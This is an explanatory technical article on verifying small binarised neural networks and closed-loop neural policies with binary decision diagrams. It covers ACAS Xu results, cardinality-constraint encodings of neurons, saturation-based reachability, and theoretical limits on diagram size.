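# Verifying small discrete neural networks and policies with binary decision diagrams

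## What exhaustive verification asks, and what a decision diagram is

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function, whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. Different parts of the function can share one piece of the graph, so the graph can be far smaller than a list of every input with its output. Engineers have used BDDs since the 1980s to check digital circuit designs, including designs with more states than any program could visit one by one. A small neural network with discrete inputs is also finite, and several research groups have tried to verify such networks with BDDs. Exhaustive verification is attractive because its guarantee covers every input, including those nobody thought to test.

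### The cost of trying everything

A network with n binary inputs has 2^n possible inputs. A program can decide whether any claim of the form "whenever the input satisfies P, the output satisfies R" is true by running the network on every input and checking the result. This method, called explicit enumeration, requires no knowledge of the weights or layers, and it is very hard to improve on when the input space is small.

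*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies exhaustive verification to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Jia and Rinard rounded each measurement to a grid before it reached the network. The grid had 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles, and four speeds for each aircraft, giving 860,672 inputs, a little under 2^20. One processor core ran the larger of their two networks on all of them in 0.866 seconds, and the same results could then be used to check any number of input-output properties. ReluVal, a verifier that instead analyzes the network's internal arithmetic, took 171 seconds on several cores to check a single property.

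Enumeration time doubles with each added input bit. At 10^8 inputs per second, about a hundred times the rate Jia and Rinard got from one core, 2^36 inputs would take about 11 minutes, 2^48 about a month, and 2^64 about 5,800 years. A thousand such machines would still need almost six years for 2^64. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2^256 possible values, too many to enumerate on any hardware. If decision diagrams are useful for networks, it is above roughly 40 input bits, where enumeration is no longer the obvious choice.

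### Two questions that need separate answers

The all-inputs question is whether a network, considered on its own, has some property for every input. The usual example is robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to all images that differ from a given image in at most r pixels (a set called a Hamming ball). Another example is equivalence, meaning that a compressed network always gives the same output as the original.

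The closed-loop question is whether a policy acting in its environment can ever reach an unsafe state from any of the allowed initial states. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and that action determines the next state.

Proving a property of a network for all inputs does not prove that the closed-loop system is safe, as *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) demonstrated on the same aircraft system. Much of the earlier verification work on these networks had checked properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and closing, the network commands a turn". Even if that property holds on every input, the aircraft can still collide, because the turn may come too late or a later advisory may undo it. Bak and Tran divided the set of collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and traced each one backwards in time, looking for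 a path that began with the aircraft out of range of each other. They usually found one in under a minute, and the aircraft also collided when they replayed such paths on the original networks without any rounding. In one case, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's line of flight when the system turned it back towards that line.

Conversely, a network may violate a property on an input that the closed loop never produces. Whether the violation matters depends on how much one trusts the model of the environment.

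### A binarised neuron is a counting condition

A BDD can represent a network only if the network is a Boolean function. The simplest case is the binarised neural network (BNN), whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. In *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016), Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues developed a way to train such networks in order to save memory and power. Their best BNN was nearly as accurate as a conventional network on the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, misclassifying 0.96% of them against 0.94%.

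Each neuron in a BNN computes its output in three steps. It first sums its weighted inputs and adds a bias b. It then applies batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by α and adds γ, all constants after training. Finally, it outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) used this layout for the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network.

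All the real-valued constants collapse into one threshold. Write s for the signed sum of the inputs. If α is positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

s ≥ T, where T = μ − b − σγ/α.

Now look at s. Each term is a weight times an input, and it equals +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ. With n inputs and a agreements, s = a − (n − a) = 2a − n. So the neuron fires exactly when a is at least (n + T)/2, and since a is a whole number, one can round that up to an integer k. An input with weight +1 agrees when it is true, and an input with weight −1 agrees when it is false. The neuron's entire behaviour is therefore "at least k of these n literals are true", where a literal is a variable or its negation. That is a cardinality constraint. (If α is negative the inequality flips, and the result is another cardinality constraint with every literal negated.)

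Narodytska and colleagues give an example of a small block that loses most of its numerical detail when reduced to logic. It has two inputs with weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The threshold T is about −1.27 and (n + T)/2 is about 0.37, so k is 1 and the block computes "x1 or not x2".

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) writes the same object as a "reified" cardinality constraint, y = (sum of literals ≥ b), meaning that the output variable y is true exactly when the condition holds. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) puts the output layer into this form too. That layer picks the class with the largest score, so it compares pairs of signed sums. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels the inputs that have the same weight in both, leaving a signed sum over the remaining inputs to compare with a threshold.

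The running example is a neuron with three inputs, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1. It fires when A + B − C is at least 1. Since −C equals (not-C) − 1, adding 1 to both sides gives A + B + not-C ≥ 2, so the neuron fires when at least two of A, B and not-C are 1.

| A | B | C | A + B − C | How many of A, B, not-C are true | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | no |
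| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) derives the same function from a neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a bias of −0.52. So a neuron with real-valued weights can in principle be compiled, as long as its inputs are binary and its activation is a step function. But when the weights are unequal, the neuron generally compares a weighted sum, rather than a plain count, with a threshold, and compiling it can take much more computation.

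### The diagram

Start with the most wasteful picture of the neuron, a full decision tree. It tests A at the root, B on the next level and C on the third, and it ends in eight leaves, one for each row of the table. Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, published in 1986, gave the conditions that turn such a picture into something a program can compute with. Every path must test the variables in the same fixed order, though it may skip some. Two reduction rules then apply:

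- If both branches of a node lead to the same place, remove the node, since its test makes no difference.
- If two nodes are the roots of identical subgraphs, keep one and point all the arrows there.

Applying these to the tree reduces its seven decision nodes to four. Whatever the value of C, the neuron always fires when A and B are both 1 and never fires when both are 0, so the tests of C in those two cases can be removed. The two remaining tests of C, one for when only A is 1 and one for when only B is 1, are identical and can be merged.

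The root of the diagram tests A. If A is 1, the next node tests B, where 1 gives the answer 1 and 0 leads to a node that tests C. If A is 0, a different node tests B, where 1 leads to the same C node and 0 gives the answer 0. The C node gives 1 when C is 0 and 0 when C is 1. Each node represents what must still be remembered about the inputs read so far. Both paths to the C node have one true literal and need one more, so the diagram stores that situation once, whether A or B supplied the true literal. Zhang and colleagues build the diagram of every cardinality constraint this way, as a grid with a step in one direction for each true literal and in the other for each false one.

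Bryant proved that each function has exactly one reduced diagram for a fixed variable order. This property, called canonicity, accounts for most of the usefulness of BDDs. To test whether two networks are equivalent, a program builds both diagrams under the same order and checks that they are identical. The diagram of a function that is never 1 is the single end node 0, so a program can test satisfiability (whether any input gives 1) in constant time by comparing the diagram with that node. If a function does not depend on some input, no node in its diagram tests that input.

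To check a property, a program builds one diagram for the inputs that satisfy P and another for the inputs on which the output violates R, takes the AND of the two, and compares the result with 0. If the result is 0, the property holds on all 2^n inputs. Otherwise, any path from the root to the end node 1 is a counterexample, which the program can read off in at most n steps. For the small neuron, "whenever A and B are on, it fires" holds. "Whenever C is on, it stays silent" fails, and the path to 1 is A = B = C = 1.

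Counting the inputs that lead to 1 takes only slightly more work. Working upward from the end nodes, we record for each node the fraction of inputs that lead from it to 1. The C node gets 1/2. The B node under A = 1 gets the average of 1 and 1/2, which is 3/4, and the other B node gets 1/4. The root gets 1/2, so four of the eight inputs lead to 1, as in the table. This takes one pass over the diagram, however many inputs it represents. Zhang and colleagues argue that for robustness this count is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because some misclassified input almost certainly exists near any given image, and confirming that tells us little.

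Two diagrams related to the BDD appear repeatedly in the literature on networks and policies. An algebraic decision diagram (ADD) is a BDD whose end nodes carry numbers or other values, so a single diagram can, for example, map every state of an aircraft encounter to one of five advisories. A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on formulas over groups of variables, whereas a BDD branches on one variable. Darwiche (2023) notes in *Logic for Explainable AI* that an SDD can be exponentially smaller than a BDD.

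A BDD can also hold a set of states, which is what the closed-loop question requires. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, sets out the standard encoding. A quantity with N possible values takes log2 N bits, rounded up, so five advisories take three. A set of states is then the Boolean function that gives 1 on its members, union is OR, and intersection is AND. The environment's rule for what follows what is a function over two copies of the variables, one for the current state and one for the next. From these a program can compute the image of a set, meaning all the states one step away, without listing any of them. It repeats the step until no new states turn up, and canonicity makes that stopping test easy as well, since the old set and the new one have become the same graph. (Saturation is a cleverer schedule for the same computation.)

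### Where the difficulty goes

Checking whether a BDD is satisfiable takes constant time once the diagram is built, but building it can take exponential time. Deciding whether an arbitrary Boolean expression has a satisfying input is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. If a program could always build a circuit's diagram quickly, it could solve every satisfiability problem quickly by building the diagram and comparing it with 0.

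The algorithm for AND and OR walks down two diagrams at once, starting with the pair of roots. At each pair it takes whichever variable comes first in the order, sets it to 0 and to 1, and handles the two resulting pairs in the same way. A table of finished pairs prevents repeated work, so the running time and the size of the result are each at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes. (Negation is easier, since it only swaps the end nodes 0 and 1.) A single step is manageable, but a network takes many. A first-layer neuron is a cardinality constraint over the inputs and has a modest diagram. A second-layer neuron is a cardinality constraint over first-layer outputs, each of which is already a function of all the inputs, so its diagram has to combine all of theirs. For m diagrams of 100 nodes each, the bound on the combined size is 100^m. The actual size is often far smaller because reduction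 removes many nodes, but nothing guarantees it. Shi and colleagues make the same point about SDDs, where joining two takes polynomial time but a sequence of joins can take exponential time.

Reducing a complete truth table would avoid the intermediate diagrams, but writing out the table is the enumeration that the diagram was supposed to replace. Building a network's diagram is therefore practical only if every intermediate diagram, as well as the final one, fits in memory. The diagrams' sizes depend on the function and, sometimes drastically, on the variable order.

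### What "exhaustive" covers

A completed check covers every input of the discrete model as encoded. How far the result applies to a deployed system depends on how the model was made discrete.

Continuous inputs can sometimes be made discrete without changing the classifier's output. Darwiche gives a decision tree that tests a patient's age at 18 and 40 and body-mass index at 25, 27 and 30. The tree treats all patients between two neighbouring cut points alike, so three age bands and four index bands give twelve cases that cover every possible patient. Digital images are already discrete, but they have many input bits. Courbariaux and colleagues feed 8-bit pixel values to the first layer of their networks, and at that precision a 28 by 28 image has 6,272 input bits. Reducing each pixel to black or white leaves 784 bits, and a result about those bits applies to a system that actually receives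 black-and-white images.

A network that adds up continuous measurements usually has no convenient cut points, so the measurements have to be rounded. Jia and Rinard have the deployed controller round its sensor readings to the same grid used in the check, so the check covers what actually runs. They can also enumerate on the target implementation, which accounts for floating-point error. A diagram compiled from a mathematical description of the network does not account for that error. If T puts (n + T)/2 very close to a whole number, the deployed arithmetic may round to a different k from the one in the diagram. If the rounding is done only in the analysis, the guarantee covers only the rounded model. Zhang and colleagues cite results showing that a quantised network does not necessarily keep the properties of the real-valued network it came from.

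In the closed-loop case, the encoding also includes the environment. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and they checked for collisions once per second. When they restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the system safe after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof holds for the rounded system under those assumptions, and they state that it does not establish the safety of the original. The collisions they found are better evidence about the original, because anyone can replay a counterexample on the unrounded networks and check whether the aircraft still collide. The idealised assumptions also do little to excuse a collision, since noise cannot have caused a failure that occurs with perfect sensors and a predictable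 intruder.

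## How saturation builds reachable sets, and what it needs from a model

The closed-loop question depends on the reachable set, which is all the states that a policy and its environment can get into. In *Saturation*, Ciardo, Lüttgen and Siminiceanu (2001) introduced an algorithm that builds this set in an unusual order, which keeps the intermediate diagrams small when each event reads and changes only a few neighbouring variables. This property is called locality. A neural network usually reads all of its inputs before it produces an output, so the algorithm may not help much here.

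### Breadth-first search on diagrams

An example system has four bits, x1 to x4, and three events. The events swap x1 with x2, x2 with x3, and x3 with x4, each only if the two bits differ. They overlap because x2 and x3 each appear in two events. *A Decision Diagram Operation for Reachability* (Brand, Bäck and Laarman, 2022) uses the same pattern of overlaps to illustrate saturation. The system starts in the state 1100. Swaps preserve the number of 1s, so the reachable set is the six states with exactly two 1s, but a program has to compute this set.

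The Boolean function for the current set, S(x), is initially "x1 and x2 and not x3 and not x4". The events go into the transition relation R(x, x′), where x is the current state and x′ the next. The swap of x3 and x4 contributes this condition:

(x3 ≠ x4) ∧ (x3′ = x4) ∧ (x4′ = x3) ∧ (x1′ = x1) ∧ (x2′ = x2)

Without the last two clauses, x1 and x2 could take any value after the swap. R is the OR of three such conditions. Programs usually place each xi directly before its copy xi′ in the variable order, so the diagram can check "xi′ = xi" immediately. If all the current bits came first, the diagram would have to encode all their values before reaching the copies.

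The image of S is

Image(S, R) = (∃x: S(x) ∧ R(x, x′)), with x′ renamed to x.

The AND keeps the pairs whose first state lies in S. The quantifier ∃x then removes the current bits one at a time. For each bit, the program sets it to 0, sets it to 1, and takes the OR of the two results. This leaves every next state that has at least one predecessor in S. Renaming turns the copies back into ordinary variables, so the same operation can be applied to the result.

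Breadth-first search repeats this until S stops changing. From 1100, the first step adds 1010, the second adds 1001 and 0110, the third adds 0101, and the fourth adds 0011. The fifth adds nothing, so S is a fixpoint, meaning that S = S ∪ Image(S, R). The number of steps that add states equals the distance from the initial state to the farthest reachable state.

With decision diagrams, it can be worth expanding the same state more than once, which a program that visits states one by one should never do. This is because the work of computing an image depends on the number of nodes in the diagram, not the number of states in the set. In *The saturation algorithm for symbolic state-space exploration* (2006), Ciardo, Marmorstein and Siminiceanu compared applying the relation only to the newest states with applying it to all known states. They found that the newest states, those at exactly distance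 d, are often hard to represent compactly, so applying the relation to all known states can be better.

### Why memory runs out in the middle

The peak size of a computation is the largest total number of nodes that the program holds at any moment. It is often far larger than the final diagram, in many cases by a factor of hundreds or thousands, according to Ciardo and colleagues. Ciardo, Zhao and Jin (2009) argue in *Parallel symbolic state-space exploration is difficult, but what is the alternative?* that the peak makes these methods brittle, because it is hard to predict and the program fails when the peak exceeds the available memory.

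In a larger version of the swapping example, 40 bits start as twenty 1s followed by twenty 0s, and any neighbouring pair can swap. The reachable set contains all 138 billion arrangements of twenty 1s and twenty 0s. Its diagram has only 440 nodes, because paths from the root that have passed the same number of 1s and 0s lead to the same node.

Breadth-first search takes 400 steps to get there. After 200 steps it holds the arrangements that are at most 200 swaps from the start. The number of swaps an arrangement needs equals the number of pairs in which a 0 stands somewhere before a 1, so the diagram must also count these pairs. The paths that have passed ten 1s and ten 0s all meet in one node of the final diagram, but at step 200 they end in 101 nodes, one for each count from 0 to 100. The whole diagram then has about 8,100 nodes, more than 18 times its final size. The extra nodes all record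 how far each state is from the start, which doesn't affect whether the state is reachable.

### Finishing the bottom first

Saturation finishes the lower part of the diagram before starting on the upper part, so it doesn't find states in order of their distance from the initial states. The result is still correct, because a program can fire events in any order as long as it keeps trying each one until none of them adds a new state.

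The program first groups the events by the highest variable (the one closest to the root) that each event reads or changes. In the four-bit system, the swap of x3 and x4 belongs to x3, the swap of x2 and x3 to x2, and the swap of x1 and x2 to x1, so x4 has no events.

A node represents a set of endings, where an ending is a combination of values for the node's variable and all lower ones that leads to the end node 1. An event that belongs to the node's level or a lower one neither reads nor changes any variable above, so it can act on the endings alone. If an ending is possible after some beginning, the ending that the event produces from it is possible after the same beginning. A node is saturated when no such event adds an ending to it. The program works upwards from the lowest level, and at each node it fires that level's events until they produce no new endings. Whenever a firing creates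 a new node at a lower level, the program saturates that node before it continues with the upper one.

In the four-bit system, the diagram of 1100 is a chain of four nodes. The x4 node has no events. The x3 node has the single ending 00, and swapping equal bits does nothing. The x2 node has the ending 100. Swapping x2 and x3 turns this into 010, which needs a new x3 node with the ending 10. The program immediately saturates the new node, which adds the ending 01, and then attaches it to the x2 node. The x2 node now has the endings 100, 010 and 001, and further swaps add nothing.

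At the root, the set is a 1 followed by any of those three endings. Swapping x1 and x2 turns 1010 and 1001 into 0110 and 0101. The result needs a new x2 node with the endings 110 and 101, and saturating that node adds 011. One firing at the root therefore adds three states, which completes the set of six. The three include 0011, which breadth-first search found last.

Ciardo and colleagues proved in 2006 that a node can appear in the final diagram only if it is saturated, because if an event could still add an ending to the node, some reachable state would be missing. Breadth-first search fills its tables with unsaturated nodes and must eventually discard them all, whereas saturation stores a node in its tables only once it is saturated. Some saturated nodes also turn out to be unnecessary, for instance when a node with more endings replaces them. In the 40-bit example, every saturated node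 represents "exactly j 1s among the remaining m bits" and belongs to the final diagram, so the program never holds more than the final 440 nodes and the few it is still working on.

Besides locality, the original algorithm required the effect of each event to be a product of separate effects, one for each variable. Ciardo and colleagues give a swap of two bits as an example that breaks this rule. If x1 may change from 0 to 1 and x2 may independently change from 0 to 1, then 00 could become 11, which is not a swap. They fix this by splitting the swap into two events, one for 10 → 01 and one for 01 → 10, or by merging the two bits into one variable with four values. Ciardo and Yu later relaxed the requirement by dividing the transition relation into events and then writing each event as an AND of smaller conditions, each of which may involve several variables.

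### The classical results

Decision diagrams had already handled very large models before saturation existed. In *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) used breadth-first methods to check a simple processor pipeline with three stages and four registers, varying the register width from 1 to 12 bits. The 12-bit version had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. For an 8-bit version that could only compute exclusive-or, the transition relation had 42,000 nodes and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation. Ciardo and colleagues later estimated that programs of that period that stored states one by one could handle about a million.

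Burch and colleagues attribute this success to grouping the variables by bit position, with the first bits of all the registers together, then the second bits, and so on. Only a fixed number of signals, such as the carry of an addition, passed from one group to the next, so the transition relation grew in proportion to the number of bits. They warned that an operation such as multiplication, which passes more than a constant amount of information between positions, would quickly make the diagram unmanageable. A single neuron mildly violates this condition, because its running count of true literals needs about log2 n bits after n inputs. A layer has to pass along one such count for every neuron.

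Ciardo and colleagues tested saturation in 2001 on five Petri net models. In a Petri net, tokens sit in places, and an event (called a transition) removes tokens from some places and adds them to others. Their program used multi-valued decision diagrams, which resemble BDDs except that a node can branch on a variable with more than two values. They compared saturation with an older diagram-based method and with their own earlier algorithm, which already used locality. The table gives the largest instance of each of four of these models.

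| Model | Largest instance | Reachable states | What one event touches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers, who share forks with their neighbours | 1,000 philosophers | 9.2 × 10^626 | Two neighbouring levels, except where the circle closes | Under 1 second and 390 KB; 384 times faster than the older method |
| Slotted ring, a network protocol | 50 slots | 1.7 × 10^52 | Two neighbouring levels, except where the ring closes | 38 times faster than their earlier algorithm; peak 23 times smaller than with the older method |
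| Flexible manufacturing system | 100 tokens | 2.7 × 10^21 | Two to six of 19 levels | Peak only 10 nodes above the final size |
| Queens on a chessboard | 11 queens | 1.7 × 10^5 | For a queen in row i, levels 1 to i | Slightly fewer nodes, substantially faster |

All of these runs used an 800 MHz Pentium III, and none needed more than about 10 MB for diagram nodes. In 2006, Ciardo and colleagues reported that saturation was up to five orders of magnitude faster than NuSMV, an established BDD model checker, and used up to three orders of magnitude less memory. Both figures are best cases, from asynchronous models whose parts interact mostly with their neighbours.

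A diagram can represent the 10^627 states of the thousand-philosopher model compactly because the same small piece repeats all the way down. The queens model has fewer than 170,000 states, few enough to enumerate in a moment, yet it was the hardest of the five models for every diagram method. Whether a queen may go on a square depends on the queens in many other rows, so the model's events have poor locality and its final diagram is very large. A neural network is more like the queens model than the philosophers model.

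### What has changed since

Brand and colleagues measured how much saturation depends on locality. They proposed an alternative, Reach, that doesn't need the transitions to be divided into events. Reach splits the set S by the value of the first variable, and R into four parts by that variable's value before and after a step. It calls itself on the smaller problem for the parts where the first variable keeps its value, and computes an ordinary image for the parts where it changes. It alternates between these two steps until it finds no new states.

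On a counter that runs through all n-bit numbers in steps of one, breadth-first search finds one new state per image, so it needs about 2^n images. Reach needs a number of calls proportional to n, because the numbers that start with 0 and the numbers that start with 1 give subproblems with identical diagrams, and the program looks up the second answer instead of recomputing it. Brand and colleagues note that saturation behaves like breadth-first search on this counter when it receives the transition relation in one piece. Reach also reduces to breadth-first search if every step changes the first variable, because the recursive calls then contribute nothing.

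They ran both methods on 692 benchmarks: 357 Petri nets, 300 models in the DVE language, and 35 in Promela, a language for protocols. Saturation was often faster on the small instances. On the larger Petri nets, the multi-valued version of Reach tended to be faster, by a factor of up to 100. Reach's advantage shrank as locality increased, but the correlation was weak, so locality only partly explains which method is faster.

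Newer tools also use saturation. Bajczi, Mondok and Molnár (2025) describe a generalised version in Theta, a verification framework that takes its models as logical formulas. Theta builds the diagrams by substituting values for one variable after another in the formulas, so it does not need a list of all possible values beforehand. The implementation handles only finite state spaces. It also does not yet produce a trace when a model is unsafe, so someone checking a policy would learn that a bad state is reachable but not how it is reached. On the benchmarks of a 2025 competition, generalised saturation solved four tasks, while bounded model checking, which searches for violations within a limited number of steps, solved 450 in the same category. The comparison is unfair to methods that run later, because Theta tries its methods in sequence and stops at the first that succeeds.

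Sølvsten and van de Pol (2025), in *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory*, address the memory limit by keeping the diagrams on disk. Their package, Adiar, processes nodes level by level in long sequential reads and writes, whereas a conventional package accesses memory in scattered order. On 12 image computations with large diagrams, Adiar took 23,628 seconds and BuDDy, a conventional package, took 1,827. When they cut the memory far below what BuDDy needs, Adiar slowed down by only 23%. Complete reachability runs consist mostly of operations on small diagrams, and there Adiar took 3,660 seconds against BuDDy's 44. Sølvsten and van de Pol conclude that this overhead still makes Adiar impractical for model checking. Their machines had about nine times as much disk as memory, which is enough for only three more inputs if each added input doubles the size of a diagram.

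### A controller that reads everything

None of the five models in the 2001 tests is a neural network. The claims below about networks are inferred from the algorithm's definition, not from measurements.

Suppose a policy network with a fully connected first layer reads n state bits and picks one of several actions. The natural way to model the closed loop is with one event per action: if the network chooses action a in the current state, the state changes as a prescribes. The change may be local (a left turn might alter two or three bits), but the condition depends on the entire state. The weights in a BNN are +1 or −1, never 0, so every input contributes to every first-layer sum. Unless some bit never affects the choice, every event reads the root variable, whatever the variable order.

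All the events then belong to the root. A lower node counts as saturated as soon as it exists, because it has no events to fire, so the rule that only saturated nodes enter the tables no longer keeps anything out. The program repeatedly fires the complete events at the root, which is effectively breadth-first search, and the diagram reaches the same peak size. The result is still correct, but saturation no longer has an advantage over breadth-first search.

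The direct encoding is even worse under the original product requirement. The condition "at least 10 of these 20 literals are true" is not a product of conditions on single variables, so one has to split it into events that each fix some literals and leave the others free. An event that covered two different inputs with exactly ten true literals each would have to leave free every literal on which they differ, so it would also cover an input with fewer than ten. Each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten literals therefore needs its own event. The version by Ciardo and Yu avoids this by allowing conditions on several variables, but it does not make the condition any more local.

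Some closed loops are less affected. Other vehicles, doors or random faults may change the state independently of the network, and those events stay local if the model lets them happen separately from the action. If a policy reads only a few state variables, one can place those variables, and the ones its actions change, near the bottom of the order.

For the direct encoding, Reach seems a more natural choice than saturation because it takes the transition relation in one piece. However, models of a controller and its environment often contain a bit that records whose turn it is, and this bit changes at every step. Putting this bit first in the variable order creates the bad case for Reach, so it should go near the bottom.

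### Adding up the inputs one at a time

Locality depends partly on how one writes the model. An n-bit counter, for instance, can have a separate event for each position where the carry stops, instead of a single relation. The event that sets bit k and clears the bits below it touches nothing above bit k, so with the most significant bit at the root, saturation has events to fire at every level. Similarly, a model of a neuron can add up the inputs in many small events instead of testing them all in one.

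A Petri net does this by counting true and false literals. Each input has a token that shows its value. For each literal, a transition marks it as counted and puts a token in a place called "true" or "false", depending on the literal's value. For a neuron that needs k of n true literals, one transition makes it fire when "true" holds k tokens, and another makes it stay silent when "false" holds n − k + 1. Only one of these outcomes is possible, because both together would need n + 1 tokens and the two places never hold more than n. For the neuron that fires when at least two of A, B and not-C are 1, both thresholds are two. Ciardo and colleagues point out that Petri nets always satisfy the product requirement, however their places are grouped into variables, so the 184,756 events shrink to a few dozen.

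With the two counting places at the bottom of the order, the transition that counts literal i belongs to the level of literal i. This spreads the transitions over all the levels, as saturation requires. But each transition also changes a counting place, so it spans the levels from its own down to the bottom. The queens model has the same staircase pattern, and there saturation saved time but hardly any nodes.

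This encoding also inflates the number of states. Each of n literals can be true or false and counted or not yet counted, so 2^n inputs become 4^n states before the neuron produces an output. For 64 inputs, that is about 3 × 10^38 states. A paper could truthfully report that figure, although the check would cover only the original 2^64 inputs.

A chain of partial sums gives better locality. Each input is followed by a cell, initially blank, that holds the number of true literals so far. The event for input i reads the previous cell and the input, then fills in the next cell. If the variables are ordered input 1, cell 1, input 2, cell 2 and so on, each event touches at most three neighbouring variables. After i inputs, the diagram has to distinguish only i + 1 possible sums and the blank, so its size for a neuron with n inputs grows roughly as n². Once the network has finished, the event for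 an action can be local too, because it can read an output bit instead of the whole state.

Small steps make the events local by storing each neuron's partial sum in the state, but these sums can still make the diagram large when a layer has more than one neuron. All the neurons in a layer read the same inputs, so the diagram has to track their partial sums together from one input to the next. After 20 inputs, a single neuron has at most 21 different sums. Ten neurons can have up to about a million combinations of sums, one for each setting of the 20 inputs, and the diagram may need a separate node for every combination that occurs.

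Erasing the cells as soon as each neuron finishes would not remove the problem, because the neuron's output bit has to stay until the next layer has read it. While the state contains both the inputs and the output bits, the diagram must represent which inputs go with which outputs, which requires nearly the same sums. In a closed loop, the program cannot discard the inputs either, because they are the state that the action is about to change.

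## What theory says about diagram size and variable order

The partial sums that enlarge a closed-loop computation also determine the size of the diagram for a network on its own. For any Boolean function of n variables, the size is found by counting the nodes at each level. Fixing the first i variables in the order leaves a function of the other n − i variables. There are 2^i ways to fix them, and two of these ways lead to the same node exactly when they leave the same function. Each level therefore has one node for each distinct remaining function that depends on the next variable. Most of the theory of diagram size is about estimating the number of these functions.

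### Why most functions do not compress

There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n variables, because each of the 2^n inputs can have either output. Most of them therefore take about 2^n bits to write down in any notation. We can write down a diagram with s nodes by listing each node's variable and two successors, which takes log2 n + 2 log2 s bits per node. When s is near 2^n/n, this is about 2n bits per node, so most functions need at least roughly 2^n/(2n) nodes. The factor of 2 disappears if we count diagrams that differ only in how their nodes are numbered as one. Picking the best variable order for each function hardly changes the result, since specifying an order takes fewer than n log2 n bits.

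No function needs many more nodes than this. With 13 variables, the number of nodes can at most double from one level to the next over the first ten levels, which gives at most 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 1,023 nodes. The last three levels can hold at most 240, 12 and 2 nodes, because those are the numbers of different functions of the last three, two and one variables that depend on the first of them. The largest possible diagram therefore has 1,277 nodes. *An iterative approach for counting reduced ordered binary decision diagrams* (2022) counts how many of the 2^8192 functions of 13 variables have diagrams of each size and finds the same maximum. It also describes an earlier proof that, as n grows, almost all functions have diagrams about as large as the largest.

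For 64 inputs, 2^n/n is about 2.9 × 10^17 nodes. Each node takes more than 64 bits to store, so the diagram of a typical function would be larger than its truth table. Only functions with some structure have small diagrams.

A network's function has structure. A BNN with 64 inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output neuron has 650 weights and 11 thresholds, so there are fewer than 2^720 such networks. The counting argument implies nothing about a set of functions this small. But a short description doesn't guarantee a small diagram. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (de Colnet, Laarman and Lee, 2026) points to several families of very simple formulas whose diagrams are exponentially large.

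### A single neuron

For a BNN neuron that needs k of n literals to be true, Zhang and colleagues build a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. The grid has k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is four for the neuron with A, B and not-C, and at most 1,056 for a neuron with 64 inputs.

For integer weights, Shi and colleagues give a bound of O(nW), where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The diagram only has to distinguish the possible partial sums, of which there are at most about W at each level. Real-valued weights can be multiplied by a constant and truncated to integers, but each extra bit of precision doubles W. With this method they could compile neurons with hundreds of inputs, whereas an earlier algorithm for arbitrary weights had worked for neurons with dozens.

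Large weights do not always produce a large diagram. Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2014), in *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, compare these two conditions:

3x1 + 2x2 + 4x3 ≤ 5

30001x1 + 19999x2 + 39998x3 ≤ 50007

Both forbid x3 together with x1 or x2 and allow everything else. They are the same function and have the same diagram. (A pseudo-Boolean constraint is a condition of this kind, a weighted sum of 0/1 variables compared with a constant, which is also what a neuron with binary inputs computes.)

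Even with arbitrary real weights, the diagram's size stays far below 2^n/n. After i inputs, the remaining n − i inputs can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts to the sum. Each amount sets a cut-off that the partial sum must meet for the total to reach the threshold. These cut-offs divide the possible partial sums into at most 2^(n−i) + 1 groups, and sums in the same group share a node. Since the level after i inputs also has at most 2^i nodes, no level has more than about 2^(n/2) nodes.

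| Weights | Limit on the number of nodes | For 64 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | k(n − k + 1) | 1,056 |
| Integers from −127 to 127 | n times (sum of absolute weights + 1) | about 520,000 |
| Any real numbers | about 3 · 2^(n/2) | about 13 billion |

Compiling a neuron with arbitrary weights is NP-hard, as Shi and colleagues note. An argument that Abío and colleagues use for a related result shows why. The subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly K. If those numbers are the weights, the conditions "sum ≤ K" and "sum ≤ K − 1" differ only on inputs whose sum is exactly K. A program that could compile every neuron quickly could therefore solve the subset-sum problem by building both diagrams with the same variable order and checking whether they are identical.

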